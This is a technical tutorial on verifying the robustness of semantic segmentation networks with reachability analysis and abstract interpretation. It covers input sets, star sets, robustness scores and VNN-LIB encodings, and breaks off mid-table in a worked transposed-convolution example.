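# Verifying Semantic Segmentation Networks with Reachability Analysis and Abstract Interpretation

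## Segmentation networks and what a verifier computes

Semantic segmentation gives every pixel of an image a class label, such as road, building or pedestrian. *Benchmark* (Pal, Lee and Johnson, 2023), a collection of test networks for verification tools, lists self-driving vehicles, therapy planning and computer-aided diagnosis among its uses. As with other neural networks, a very slight change to the input can change a segmentation network's output. Verifying such a network means proving that its labels stay the same for every image in a defined set, called the *input set*. This set might contain every image whose pixels each differ from those of a given photograph by at most a small amount ε, called the *perturbation radius*.

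### From image to label mask

A digital image is an array of numbers with a height, a width and one or more colour channels. A segmentation network turns it into another array, usually of the same height and width, whose channels hold raw class scores (*logits*) instead of colours. With 11 classes, each pixel has 11 logits, and the class with the largest logit becomes the pixel's label. The resulting grid of labels is the label mask.

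Hashemi, Sasaki and colleagues show how logits determine a pixel's label in *Scaling Data-Driven Probabilistic Robustness Analysis for Semantic Segmentation Neural Networks*, using one pixel of an outdoor scene with 12 classes. The logit for sky is 0.6923 and the logit for tree is 0.5236, with lower scores for pedestrian and building, so the pixel is labeled sky. The margin over tree is about 0.17, and a perturbation that closes it changes the label to tree. Many networks end with a softmax layer, which rescales each pixel's scores into positive numbers that sum to one. Softmax preserves their order, so a verifier can ignore it and compare logits.

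Most segmentation networks have an encoder followed by a decoder. The encoder consists mainly of convolutions, in which each output value is a weighted sum of a small window of input values plus a constant, with the same weights at every position. A ReLU (rectified linear unit), which replaces negative values with zero, usually follows a convolution. Pooling layers shrink the array by keeping only the maximum or the average of each small block. Shrinking lets later layers combine information from a wide area of the image, but it loses detail about where objects are. The decoder enlarges the array with upsampling layers, typically transposed convolutions, which spread each value over a window of the output. Upsampling alone cannot recover the lost detail, so many networks add skip connections, which copy arrays from the encoder to the decoder.

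The standard example is the U-Net, which Ronneberger, Fischer and Brox (2015) designed for microscope images. An earlier method ran the network once for each pixel, on a patch of the image around it, whereas the U-Net labels the whole image in one run. Each encoder step applies two 3 × 3 convolutions, each followed by a ReLU, and then a 2 × 2 max-pooling that halves the height and width. The number of channels doubles from step to step. Each decoder step upsamples, halves the number of channels with a 2 × 2 convolution, attaches the matching encoder array as extra channels, and applies two more 3 × 3 convolutions with ReLUs. A final 1 × 1 convolution maps the 64 values at each pixel to one score per class. The original U-Net has 23 convolutional layers.

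For verification, it is useful to divide layers into linear and nonlinear ones. Convolution, transposed convolution, average pooling and concatenation only scale and add values, apart from a constant term, so it is fairly easy to propagate sets of images through them. Most of the difficulty comes from ReLU and max-pooling, because they behave differently in different parts of the input set.

### Why testing cannot cover the input set

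Running a network on perturbed copies of an image can't check its robustness to every possible perturbation. If pixel values are real numbers, there are infinitely many possible inputs. If pixels are restricted to whole grey levels, the number is finite but still far too many to test. For a 28 × 28 image of a digit, letting each pixel stay the same or move up or down by one level already gives 3⁷⁸⁴ images, a number with 375 digits.

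A network may pass on a large sample of images and still fail on an image between the sampled ones, as Liu, Strong and colleagues (2020) point out in *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks*, and an attacker will look for such images. Testing can still disprove robustness, since one image with a changed label is enough, and verification tools use it for this purpose. In a 2025 tool competition, NNV (Neural Network Verification), a MATLAB toolbox from Vanderbilt University, began each problem by sampling inputs in search of a counterexample and attempted a proof only when it found none, according to Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*.

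### Reachable sets, soundness and completeness

Write f for the network, X for the input set and Y for the set of acceptable outputs. The property to prove is that f(x) lies in Y for every x in X. For a single pixel, Y contains every output in which the logit of the expected class is larger than all the other logits of that pixel. The *reachable set* is the set of all outputs the network can produce from X:

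R = { f(x) : x in X }

The property holds exactly when R lies inside Y. A verifier can build R layer by layer, because each layer's output set is the next layer's input set.

R can be computed exactly for ReLU networks, but the amount of computation can grow exponentially. When a ReLU's input takes both negative and positive values over the set (an *unstable* ReLU), the exact method splits the set in two and processes each part separately. In *Star-Based Reachability Analysis of Deep Neural Networks*, Tran, Lopez and colleagues put the worst case for N ReLUs at about 2ᴺ pieces, although they expect far fewer in practice. Most analyses of large networks therefore compute an *over-approximation*, a set that contains all of R and possibly more. If this larger set lies inside Y, then so does R, which completes the proof. If part of it falls outside Y, the result is inconclusive, because no image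 in X may actually produce those outputs.

A verification method is *sound* if a property holds whenever the method reports that it does. It is *complete* if, given enough time, it always determines whether the property holds, rather than answering "unknown". Over-approximation preserves soundness but gives up completeness, unless the tool can refine its answer by splitting the problem into smaller cases. PyRAT, a verifier from the French research institute CEA List, can split problems in this way. In the report by Kaulen and colleagues, its developers describe it as sound in general and complete for ReLU networks.

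Running time limits complete methods in practice. Every problem in that competition has a time limit, and a tool that exceeds it scores zero, the same as one that answers "unknown". The general problem is NP-hard, so nobody expects a complete method to be fast on every network.

Soundness also depends on how a verifier handles rounding. Most proofs treat the network as a function on real numbers, but a computer rounds every intermediate result. Albarghouthi's textbook *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) cites work by Jia and Rinard showing that a network verified over the real numbers may fail to be robust in machine arithmetic. Some tools, such as PyRAT, account for rounding. If a tool does not, its proof covers an idealised network that computes with exact real numbers.

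### Computing with sets in place of single values

The general theory behind these methods is abstract interpretation, which Patrick and Radhia Cousot introduced in 1977 for analysing computer programs. It runs a program on a description of a set of values instead of on one value. For each operation, the analyst supplies a version that takes such descriptions and returns one that covers every possible result. If each version is sound, any chain of them is also sound, so the method extends to neural networks, which are chains of simple operations.

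Intervals are the simplest description. A pixel with brightness r becomes the interval [r − ε, r + ε], and an image becomes a list of intervals, one per pixel. The verifier pushes intervals through a weighted sum by multiplying both ends of each interval by its weight, swapping them if the weight is negative, and adding up the lower ends and the upper ends separately. It handles a function that never decreases, such as ReLU, by applying the function to both ends.

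Albarghouthi works this through by hand for a two-input network that computes ReLU(2x₁ + x₂). The last column below is for a modified version of the example, with 3 subtracted before the ReLU to make the ReLU unstable.

| Quantity | ReLU(2x₁ + x₂) | ReLU(2x₁ + x₂ − 3) |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ | [0, 1] | [0, 1] |
| x₂ | [2, 3] | [2, 3] |
| Input to the ReLU | [2·0 + 2, 2·1 + 3] = [2, 5] | [−1, 2] |
| Output | [2, 5] | [0, 2] |

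One pass through the network covers infinitely many inputs, and the answer is exact in both columns, although interval arithmetic usually gives inexact answers. Another network in the same textbook adds its input to the negative of that input, so its output is always 0. Given the input interval [0, 1], interval arithmetic adds [0, 1] to [−1, 0] and returns [−1, 1]. It keeps a range for each value but does not record how the values depend on one another, so it includes combinations that can never occur. Convolutional networks have many such dependencies because neighbouring outputs of a convolution share input pixels. A skip connection adds more because the two arrays combined in the decoder come from the same image.

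The verifier compares the intervals of the output logits. Suppose a pixel has two classes with logits in [0.1, 0.2] and [0.3, 0.4]. The second class has the higher logit for every image in the set, which proves the pixel's classification. If the second interval were [0.15, 0.4], the two would overlap and the proof would fail, whether or not any image in the set actually gives the first class the higher logit.

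A proof of this kind that fails with intervals can succeed if the verifier tracks dependencies. Let a and b be unknowns between −1 and 1, and let the two logits be 2 + a and 4 + a + b. Their intervals, [1, 3] and [2, 6], overlap, but the second logit minus the first is 2 + b, which is at least 1, so the second class always wins. Zonotopes and star sets retain such shared unknowns, which makes them more precise than intervals, but they need more computing time and memory.

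How loose the intervals become depends on the network as well as the function it computes. Wang, Albarghouthi and colleagues (2020) proved in *Interval Universal Approximation for Neural Networks* that any continuous function on a bounded domain can be approximated by a network whose interval bounds are as tight as one likes. This is of limited practical help because, under standard assumptions of complexity theory, they also proved that there is no efficient general way to build such networks. The result still means that two networks with nearly the same behaviour can differ greatly in how much anyone can prove about them.

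### Why segmentation is harder than classification

An image classifier gives one label per image. With 11 classes, proving that the label is stable takes ten comparisons, one against each other class. A segmentation network labels every pixel, so the verifier has to make these comparisons at each one. NNV's tutorial *Semantic Segmentation* uses the example of a 128 × 128 image with 11 classes, for which the network produces 128 × 128 × 11 = 180,224 output values. Verifying all 16,384 pixels takes 163,840 comparisons between logits. The verifier may prove some pixels robust, find counterexamples for others and leave the rest undecided.

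The comparisons account for only part of the time and memory a verifier needs. A classifier's layers shrink towards the output, so by the last layers the verifier is handling only a few numbers. In a segmentation network, the decoder restores the array to full image size. The set description has already gained terms at the encoder's unstable ReLUs, and it has to grow with the array, so the verifier often runs out of memory before it runs out of time.

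The layers were also an obstacle. Kouvaros, Leofante and colleagues (2023) note in *Verification of Semantic Key Point Detection for Aircraft Pose Estimation* that most verification research had dealt with networks in which each layer feeds only the next. Skip connections, transposed convolutions and concatenation ruled out many existing tools, and the team had to overhaul its own verifier, Venus, before it could load a U-Net.

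### A short history

Researchers began applying interval arithmetic to neural network verification around 2018. In 2019, Tran and colleagues introduced star sets to the problem in *Star-based reachability analysis of deep neural networks*. They tested the method on ACAS Xu, a family of small networks for avoiding aircraft collisions. On average, their exact analysis ran about 19 times faster than Reluplex, an earlier complete verifier, and their over-approximation ran about 118 times faster.

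Those networks take only a few numbers as input. In *Verification of Deep Convolutional Neural Networks Using ImageStars*, Tran, Bak and colleagues (2020) extended star sets to arrays with height, width and channels, and applied them to VGG16 and VGG19, two large image classifiers. The input sets were small and derived from known attacks, so the result is stronger evidence that the method can handle large networks than that it can handle large perturbations.

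A year later, Tran, Pal and colleagues (2021) took up segmentation in *Robustness Verification of Semantic Segmentation Neural Networks Using Relaxed Reachability*. They wrote that nobody had yet considered the problem. They added transposed and dilated convolutions to NNV, and a way to trade precision for speed. They evaluated the method on datasets that included M2NIST, whose 64 × 84 images contain several handwritten digits.

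Later work turned to U-Nets, largely with other tools. VNN-COMP, the annual competition for neural network verifiers, added a U-Net benchmark named Carvana in 2022. *The Fourth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2023)* (2023) lists one tool for it, α,β-CROWN, with 39 verified instances. That tool propagates linear bounds rather than star sets. Also in 2023, Kouvaros and colleagues analysed a 75-layer U-Net with about two million parameters that Boeing had built to locate runway markings during landing. By their count, the networks in the 2021 study had at most 22 layers.

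## Stating the property: which images, which pixels, which verdict

A robustness proof covers only the images in its input set. Two studies can both report that 95% of pixels are robust, but these results mean different things if one study allowed independent noise in every pixel and the other only dimmed the whole image slightly. The studies may also differ on which label a pixel has to keep and what counts as a failure.

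### The input set

The most common choice is the L∞ ball, the set of all images within a perturbation radius ε of an image x₀:

X = { x : |x(i, j) − x₀(i, j)| ≤ ε for every pixel (i, j) }

Each pixel varies independently, so a 64 × 84 greyscale image gives a set with 5,376 free variables. The segmentation tutorial for NNV builds such a set from pixel values between 0 and 1, with ε = 0.005, or about 1.3 grey levels on the 0-to-255 scale. It clips the set at 0 and 1 to exclude impossible pixel values.

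Independent noise is a poor model of lighting, which changes all the pixels together. Kouvaros and colleagues therefore also use a brightness set, { x₀ + α : l ≤ α ≤ u }, and a contrast set, { α · x₀ : l ≤ α ≤ u }. A single number α determines the whole image, so each set is a line segment, however many pixels the image has. The brightness segment with α between −ε and ε lies inside the L∞ ball of radius ε, so a proof for the ball also covers the segment, but not the reverse, because the segment leaves out almost all of the ball. They report contrast ranges such as −0.0005 to 0.0005, which must be offsets from 1, because multiplying an image by a number near zero would turn it nearly black.

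Other sets let only part of the image vary. Kouvaros and colleagues also confine noise to small rectangles around the runway points their network has to find. *Quantifying Robustness of Medical Image Segmentation Networks Using TensorStars* (Stuart and Duggirala, 2025) studies a network that finds kidneys in three-dimensional scans. In its patch set, a small cube of voxels (three-dimensional pixels) can take any intensity in a given range, such as 100 to 102, while the rest of the scan stays fixed.

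Pal and colleagues use a bounded darkening attack on images with values from 0 to 255. It affects only pixels brighter than a threshold d, which they set to 150:

x_adv = x₀ + c · n, with 1 − Δ ≤ c ≤ 1

n(i, j) = −1 if x₀(i, j) > d, and 0 otherwise

At c = 1, every pixel above the threshold loses one grey level. Δ determines the size of the set. With Δ = 0.1, a pixel of value 200 ranges from 199 to 199.1, and with Δ = 1 it ranges from 199 to 200. Only the larger set contains the original image, which affects which verdicts are possible. All pixels share one coefficient c, so the set is again a line segment. Pal and colleagues also give a general form with a separate coefficient for each pixel, which produces a much larger, box-shaped set.

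Stuart and Duggirala use "darkening" for a far harsher change, in which each voxel above their threshold drops to between 0 and a small fraction of its original intensity. With a fraction of 0.005, a voxel of intensity 200 ends up between 0 and 1. They also model beam hardening, an X-ray artefact that makes the centre of a scan look darker than its edges. In one version, the centre loses between 50 and 51 units of intensity and the loss tapers to zero at the edges, so one variable again controls the whole pattern.

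All these sets fit a general form that Hashemi, Sasaki and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Robustness Analysis in High Dimensional Space*, write as

x_adv = x₀ + λ₁n₁ + λ₂n₂ + … + λᵣnᵣ

where each nᵢ is a fixed "noise image" and each coefficient λᵢ lies between two known bounds. The L∞ ball needs one noise image per pixel, with a single nonzero entry. Brightness needs just one, with the same value everywhere, and for contrast the noise image is a copy of x₀.

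| Input set | Free variables | Contains the original image? |
|---|---|---|
| L∞ ball | one per pixel | always |
| Brightness | 1 | if l ≤ 0 ≤ u |
| Contrast | 1 | if l ≤ 1 ≤ u |
| Patch | one per pixel in the patch | if the patch's original values lie in the allowed range |
| Darkening (Pal and colleagues) | 1, or one per bright pixel | if Δ ≥ 1 |
| Beam hardening | 1 | if the allowed loss can be 0 |

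### The output condition

Write y(i, j, m) for the logit of class m at pixel (i, j), and k for the label that this pixel should keep. The pixel keeps its label when

y(i, j, k) − y(i, j, m) > 0 for every class m other than k.

With L classes, this makes L − 1 comparisons per pixel and h · w · (L − 1) for an image of height h and width w. For 64 × 84 pixels and 11 classes, the total is 5,376 × 10 = 53,760. The inequality is strict because, as *Safety Metrics for Semantic Segmentation in Autonomous Driving* (2021) points out, two classes can share the largest logit, and the label then depends on how the software breaks the tie.

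The label k can be chosen in two ways. Hashemi and colleagues use the label that the network gives to the unperturbed image. Pal and colleagues describe robust pixels as those that keep their *correct* classification, which requires a hand-labelled mask for comparison. The first option works on unannotated images, but it measures only stability, so a network that labels every pixel of every image "background" would be perfectly robust by this measure.

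Some applications need a different condition. The landing system that Kouvaros and colleagues analysed outputs 16 heatmaps, one for each runway point, and takes the brightest pixel in each as the point's position. Robustness here means the brightest pixel in each heatmap stays the same. Each one must therefore be compared with every other pixel in its heatmap, which at 112 × 112 pixels requires 16 × 12,543 = 200,688 comparisons.

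One can also ask how large a perturbation a pixel can withstand. *Safety Metrics* defines a pixel's robustness as the smallest perturbation that changes its label. In *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation*, Massena, Friedrich and colleagues (2025) argue that the field lacks a clear definition of robustness for segmentation, and propose two that work with any score for a whole image. The worst-case performance is the lowest score that any image in the ball of radius ε can produce. The generalised robustness radius is the smallest ε at which some image's score falls below a chosen limit, such as 90% pixel accuracy. Computing either exactly is infeasible in practice, so their certificates give lower bounds. A verifier that works at a fixed ε can also give a lower bound on the radius, since one can run it at several values of ε and take the largest for which the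 proof succeeds.

### Robust, non-robust and unknown

Papers on star sets sort pixels into three groups. Hashemi and colleagues define them as follows, for an input set X around an image x₀:

- **Robust**: the pixel has the same label as in x₀ for every image in X.
- **Non-robust**: the pixel has a different label from the one in x₀ for every image in X.
- **Unknown**: some images in X change the label and others do not.

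The definition of "non-robust" is unusually strict because it requires every image in X to change the pixel's label. If X contains x₀, no pixel can be non-robust, since every pixel keeps its original label in x₀. Every L∞ ball contains its centre, so an analysis of a ball around x₀ will always find zero non-robust pixels, even if the network is easy to attack.

In other verification work, one counterexample is enough to rule out robustness. Kouvaros and colleagues count an image as non-robust if their tool finds one perturbed copy that moves a runway point. Stuart and Duggirala call a voxel *fragile* if any image in the set changes its class. A pixel whose label flips for half of the images is therefore "unknown" in one set of papers and "non-robust" or "fragile" in the other.

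In practice, "unknown" also covers pixels that the tool could not decide. The procedure of Hashemi and colleagues starts from a set that contains the network's output with high probability, and computes one interval per logit from it. If the set is an over-approximation instead, the robust and non-robust verdicts are certain. The procedure picks the class whose interval has the highest lower end and checks whether that value exceeds the upper ends of all the other intervals. If it does, the network assigns this class to the pixel for every output in the set, and the pixel is robust if the class is the original one and non-robust otherwise. If the check fails, the pixel is unknown. Its label may really vary, or the intervals may be too wide to show that it does not. A pixel that never keeps its original label but varies between two others meets the definition of non-robust, but it is also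 marked unknown because no single class has the highest logit throughout the set.

| True behaviour over the input set | Verdict by the star-set definition | What the interval check on an over-approximation can return | Verdict in the counterexample sense |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original label for every image | robust | robust or unknown | robust |
| Original label for some images only | unknown | unknown | non-robust |
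| Original label for no image | non-robust | non-robust or unknown | non-robust |

Searching for counterexamples helps separate the two kinds of unknown pixel. When the input set contains the original image, a single image in the set that changes the pixel's label proves that the label varies, so a tighter analysis of that pixel would be pointless. When the search finds nothing, the pixel stays undecided, and a tighter analysis may still prove it robust. If a study reports only the number of unknown pixels, readers cannot tell whether the network is fragile or the approximation is loose.

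### Comparing intervals or bounding differences

The interval check itself can mark a provable pixel as unknown, because the expected class's lowest logit and a rival class's highest logit usually come from different images. Bounding the difference between the two logits avoids this.

To see how much it gains, suppose both logits depend linearly on shared variables α₁, …, αᵣ, each between −1 and 1:

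y_k = c_k + Σ aᵢαᵢ and y_m = c_m + Σ bᵢαᵢ

The two methods then give these lower bounds on y_k − y_m:

- from separate intervals: c_k − c_m − Σ (|aᵢ| + |bᵢ|)
- from the difference: c_k − c_m − Σ |aᵢ − bᵢ|

Since |aᵢ − bᵢ| is never larger than |aᵢ| + |bᵢ|, the second bound is at least as good as the first. For the logits 4 + a + b and 2 + a from the previous section, the bounds are 2 − 3 = −1 and 2 − 1 = 1, and only the second proves the label. The two bounds differ most when a perturbation moves both logits in the same direction, as a change in lighting may well do.

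Bounding differences need not take more computation, either. For 64 × 84 pixels and 11 classes, it requires 53,760 lower bounds. The interval method requires 59,136 bounds, because each pixel needs a lower bound for the expected class and an upper bound for each of the others. Networks with one output per pixel don't require a choice between the two methods. The kidney network compares a single number with a threshold at each voxel, so verification requires only an interval for that number.

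### Scores for a whole image

Pal and colleagues use two scores that they take from Tran and colleagues. The *robustness value* (RV) is the percentage of pixels proved robust:

RV = 100 × N_robust / N_pixels

*Robustness sensitivity* (RS) is the number of pixels not proved robust, divided by the number of input pixels under attack:

RS = (N_non-robust + N_unknown) / N_attacked

Sensitivity (RS) is informative when the attack touches only a few pixels, because it then shows how many labels each attacked pixel leaves unproved on average. If one attacked pixel leaves 50 labels unproved, RS is 50. When the attack covers the whole image, N_attacked equals N_pixels, so RS equals 1 − RV/100 and adds no information beyond RV.

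A third score, *robust IoU*, adapts intersection over union, the usual accuracy measure for segmentation. For a class p, IoU is the number of pixels that have label p in both of two masks, divided by the number that have it in at least one. Robust IoU averages this over the classes, comparing the reference mask with the mask under attack:

RIoU = (IoU₁ + IoU₂ + … + IoU_L) / L

Pal and colleagues illustrate all three with a 4 × 4 image. These are its pixel values, with asterisks on the two that the attack may lower from 254 to 253:

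```
255   254*    2   255
255   251     0   254*
252   252     1   253
251   251   250   255
```

The three dark pixels in the third column form a digit 1 and have label 1. The other 13 are background, which has label 10. Pal and colleagues assume, without using a network, that the attack changes the labels of two background pixels to 7.

Fourteen of the 16 pixels keep their labels, so RV is 0.875 as a fraction. Two labels change and two input pixels are attacked, so RS is 1. For robust IoU, the background keeps 11 of its 13 pixels, so it scores 11/13. Class 1 is unchanged and scores 1. Class 7 occurs only in the attacked mask, so its intersection is empty and it scores 0. The mean of 11/13, 1 and 0 is 0.6154, the figure Pal and colleagues report.

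Averaging over only the two classes in the original mask would give 0.923 instead. One stray pixel with label 7 would add the same zero to the average as two do, so the score depends heavily on whether a new class appears at all. *Reachability-Based Robustness Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (Pal, 2024) defines L as the number of classes, but a digit network of this kind has 11, and eight of them appear in neither mask, so their IoU is 0/0 and undefined. The reported 0.6154 requires L = 3. The choice of L can decide whether a network passes, since Pal and colleagues suggest requiring a robust IoU of at least 0.8 for this image, which 0.923 would meet and 0.6154 does not.

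Unknown pixels also complicate robust IoU because they have no single label to put in the mask. Pal and colleagues use NNV to obtain a set of possible classes for each pixel, but the formula doesn't specify how to choose among them. A cautious analyst would choose the classes that give the lowest score.

RV has no such gap, but it can understate how many labels survive in any single image. Suppose one pixel changes its label only when the image gets brighter and another only when it gets darker. No image changes both, yet RV counts both as lost. RV is therefore a lower bound on the percentage of labels that survive in the worst image. Massena and colleagues bound the joint count using networks built so that the logits can never change by more than a fixed multiple of the change in the input. Flipping each pixel's label requires a known minimum change in the logits, and the limit applies to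 all pixels together. Combining these minimum changes, smallest first, until they reach the limit gives an upper bound on how many labels any one attack can change. This works only for networks trained under that constraint.

### How background inflates the robustness value

In many images most pixels are background, far from any boundary and easy to prove robust. They raise RV even when the object of interest is in trouble. Stuart and Duggirala therefore divide by the size of the object:

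fragility = number of fragile voxels / number of voxels of interest

The voxels of interest are those that the network assigns to the organ in the unperturbed scan. In one of the darkening tests on a 32 × 32 × 32 scan, 41 voxels provably changed class and one more was undecided. Those 41 are only 0.13% of the scan's 32,768 voxels, so RV over the whole scan would be a reassuring 99.87%. But the kidney occupies only 158 voxels, so the changes are equal to about a quarter of the organ's size. The organ count reported for this scan varies from 158 to 173 between tests, which is odd because the unperturbed scan is the same each time, but dividing by 173 still gives 24%.

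Fragility can exceed 1 because it also counts background voxels that turn into organ, and these may outnumber the organ voxels. The verifier uses an over-approximation, so it gives a range for fragility instead of an exact value. The lower end includes only voxels that provably change class, and the upper end also includes the undecided ones. The lower end can be above zero here only because the input set excludes the unperturbed scan.

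The same problem arises outside verification. *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Semantic Segmentation*, a study of attacks, finds that pixel accuracy hardly changes when a network mislabels small objects. Mean IoU has the same weakness if the pixels of each class are pooled over the whole test set. The study recommends also computing mean IoU for each image and averaging the results, which gives small objects more weight. For a verified network, RV for each class would serve a similar purpose, and it can be computed from the pixel verdicts alone.

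### Writing the property in VNN-LIB

Verification tools usually read the network from one file and the property from another. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) describes VNN-LIB, the format used at VNN-COMP, as the de facto standard for properties. It is a subset of SMT-LIB, an older language for logic solvers, and allows linear arithmetic on real numbers. The inputs are variables X_0, X_1 and so on, and the outputs are Y_0, Y_1 and so on. For the first attacked pixel of the 4 × 4 image, the input constraints are

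```
(assert (>= X_4 253))
(assert (<= X_4 254))
```

The index 4 comes from flattening the image column by column. If the network's file format flattens it row by row, X_4 is a different pixel, and the tool will verify the wrong property without warning.

A VNN-LIB file asks whether values exist that satisfy all its constraints. Robustness is a statement about every image, so the author of the file has to negate it by hand and ask for a violation. For a pixel with three classes that should keep class 0, the violation is

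```
(assert (or (>= Y_1 Y_0) (>= Y_2 Y_0)))
```

If no solution exists, the pixel is robust. A solution is a counterexample, apart from the borderline case of a tie.

Joining all 53,760 violations with "or" gives a single query about whether any label can change. One pixel whose label can change makes the answer yes, and the analyst learns nothing about the other 5,375. Computing RV therefore requires a separate query for each pixel. A tool that builds one reachable set can instead derive every pixel's verdict from that set.

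Conditions on the number of changed pixels are even harder. Suppose every attacked version of the 4 × 4 image must keep at least 90% of its labels. The condition is violated if two or more pixels change. There are 120 pairs of pixels, and with 11 classes each pair can change in 10 × 10 ways, so listing every alternative takes 12,000 entries. For a 64 × 84 image, the list would be too long to be practical. IoU is harder again because it is a ratio of two counts that both depend on the attack. Qin, Dvijotham and colleagues (2019) observe in *Verification of Non-linear Specifications for Neural Networks* that most verification methods assume output properties that are linear in the logits. They extend verification to some nonlinear properties, such as conservation of energy in a learned physics model, but pixel counts jump from one whole number to the next.

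Pal and colleagues write the scores directly into the file, requiring a variable named RV to be at least 0.9. But the listing never connects RV to the network's outputs, and it treats each Y as a finished class label instead of a logit. It therefore records what the analyst wants, but a standard tool could not check it. The upper limit on sensitivity is also inconsistent, at 100 in the text and 0.8 in the listing.

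Property files like the one for the 4 × 4 image bound each pixel separately, which describes a box and cannot capture correlations between pixels. Stuart and Duggirala report that they could not express beam hardening in VNN-LIB because the voxels depend on a common variable. Brightness and contrast have the same structure. One workaround is to add a linear layer at the front of the network that takes α as its only input and outputs the image x₀ + αn. The property file then only needs to bound α, and the encoding is exact.

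*VNN-LIB 2.0* (2026) removes some of these obstacles. Users can refer to an array element by its indices instead of flattening the image by hand, and a query can involve multiple inputs, outputs and networks, as well as hidden layers. The logical connectives and arithmetic are unchanged from version 1.0, so pixel counts and IoU are still as awkward to write.

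## Carrying a set of images through the linear layers

To analyse a network layer by layer, a verifier needs a compact description of an infinite set of images and a way to apply each layer to the whole set. NNV uses star sets. A *star set* has an anchor c, a list of generators v₁, …, vₘ, and one weight αᵢ for each generator. The weights are its *predicate variables*, and they must satisfy a system of linear constraints, Pα ≤ q. The set contains every point that permitted weights can produce:

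S = { c + α₁v₁ + α₂v₂ + … + αₘvₘ : Pα ≤ q }

When the anchor and the generators are images of the same height, width and number of channels, the star set is an *ImageStar*.

The input sets in the previous section all have this form. The original image is the anchor, the noise images are the generators, and the bounds on their coefficients are the constraints. For the L∞ ball, these bounds are −ε ≤ αᵢ ≤ ε. The anchor does not have to belong to the set. In the darkening attack with Δ = 0.1, for example, the weight is never 0, so the set excludes the original image.

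Constraints can also link several weights. Adding α₁ + α₂ ≤ ε to the L∞ ball excludes images in which the first two pixels brighten by more than ε in total. In their first paper on star sets, Tran and colleagues note that any bounded convex polyhedron is a star set. The anchor can be the zero vector, the generators can be the unit vectors, one per coordinate, and the constraints can be the polyhedron's own inequalities. A set with a dent or a hole is not convex, so describing it exactly requires a union of several star sets.

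The definition works for arrays of any shape. *NNV3* (Tumlin, Sasaki and colleagues, 2026) uses it for images, volumes and graphs. An image has a height, a width and channels, and a video or a medical volume adds a fourth dimension for frames or depth. For a graph, the set also records which nodes are connected. These representations began as separate prototypes and now share most of their code. The *TensorStar* that Stuart and Duggirala built for kidney scans is the same construction with three-dimensional arrays.

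### Why affine layers are exact

An affine layer computes f(x) = Wx + b, where W is a fixed matrix and b a fixed bias. Applying it to a point of the star set gives

f(c + Σ αᵢvᵢ) = W(c + Σ αᵢvᵢ) + b = (Wc + b) + Σ αᵢ(Wvᵢ)

The right-hand side is a point of a new star set with anchor f(c) and generators Wv₁, …, Wvₘ. The weights are the same, so the constraints Pα ≤ q still apply. The permitted weights give all the outputs the layer can produce for images in the set, and no others, so the new star set is exactly the layer's reachable set, apart from rounding.

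A verifier applies the full layer to the anchor and the layer without its bias to each generator, so a set with m generators takes m + 1 passes.

The verifier never has to write out the matrix W, because it can run the network's ordinary convolution code on the anchor and the generators. Stuart and Duggirala do this on a graphics processor with TensorFlow, a standard machine-learning library. Writing out W would mean flattening the image into a vector. For a 64 × 84 greyscale image and a convolution with one output channel of the same size, W would be a 5,376 × 5,376 matrix with about 29 million entries, although a 3 × 3 filter has only nine weights. VeriVITAL's *ImageStar & VolumeStar*, part of the documentation from the Vanderbilt laboratory behind NNV, gives this as the reason for keeping the image shape.

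### Convolution, pooling and normalisation

An example adapted from Tran and colleagues shows the rule for a single output of a convolution. Suppose the top-left corner of an image contains these four pixels, and the 4 may change by up to 2 in either direction:

```
pixels        generator      filter
0   4         0   1           1   1
2   3         0   0          -1   0
```

The filter has a bias of −1. Applied to the anchor, it gives 0 + 4 − 2 + 0 − 1 = 1. Applied to the generator without the bias, it gives 1. The output is 1 + α with −2 ≤ α ≤ 2, so it ranges from −1 to 3. Stride, the number of pixels the filter moves between outputs, only determines which outputs the layer computes. If the layer pads the border of the image with zeros, the verifier pads the anchor and the generators with zeros too.

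A *dilated* convolution leaves gaps between the pixels it reads. With a dilation factor of 2, a one-dimensional filter (w₁, w₂, w₃) reads every second value, which is the same as applying the longer filter (w₁, 0, w₂, 0, w₃). The layer is still affine, and Tran and colleagues include the dilation factor in their general result for convolutions.

Dilation lets a network combine information from a wide area without shrinking the image. The segmentation tutorial for NNV describes street-scene networks with dilation factors of 1, 2 and 4. Three consecutive 3 × 3 convolutions with these factors cover 15 × 15 pixels, compared with 7 × 7 for three ordinary ones. Uncertainty can spread over the same area, so a generator that starts with one nonzero pixel can have 225 nonzero values per channel after the three dilated layers, compared with 49 after the ordinary ones.

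Average pooling is a convolution with equal weights and no bias. In the example above, 2 × 2 pooling turns the four pixels into (0 + 4 + 2 + 3)/4 = 2.25 and the generator into 0.25, so the output ranges from 1.75 to 2.75. Max-pooling is not linear, because the largest pixel is 4 + α for some values of α and 3 for others.

Batch normalisation rescales each channel. For a value x, it computes

y = s(x − μ)/√(σ² + δ) + t

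where the network learns s and t during training, and δ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. During training, the mean μ and variance σ² depend on the images in the current batch, so the layer is not affine. At inference they are constants computed from the training set. With r = s/√(σ² + δ), the layer becomes y = rx + (t − rμ). The anchor becomes rc + t − rμ, and each generator becomes rvᵢ.

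Two consecutive affine layers can also be merged into one. According to VeriVITAL's *Layer Types*, NNV merges batch normalisation with the preceding linear layer, which saves a pass over all the generators. But the digit networks of Pal and colleagues mostly normalise after a ReLU, so there is no linear layer directly before the normalisation to merge it with, and the scaling has to be a separate step.

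### Transposed convolution

The transposed convolutions in the decoder are affine too. Each layer multiplies each input by the whole filter, writes the result into a window of the output, and adds up the values where windows overlap.

Take a one-dimensional input with two values, the filter (1, 2, 1), a stride of 2 and a bias of 1. Each input value contributes to three output positions, and the second window starts two positions after the first, so the output has five values and the windows overlap at the third. Let the input set have anchor (1, 3), generator (1, −1) and the constraint −1 ≤ α ≤ 1. The set then consists of the pairs (1 + α, 3 − α), in which one value rises as the other falls.

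For the anchor, the first input contributes (1, 2, 1, 0, 0) and the second contributes (0, 0, 3, 6, 3). Their sum is (1, 2, 4, 6, 3), and adding the bias gives (2, 3, 5, 7, 4). For the generator, the contributions are (1, 2, 1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, −1, −2, −1), which sum to (1, 2, 0, −2, −1) without adding the bias.

| Output position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anchor | 2 | 3 | 5 | 7 | 4 |
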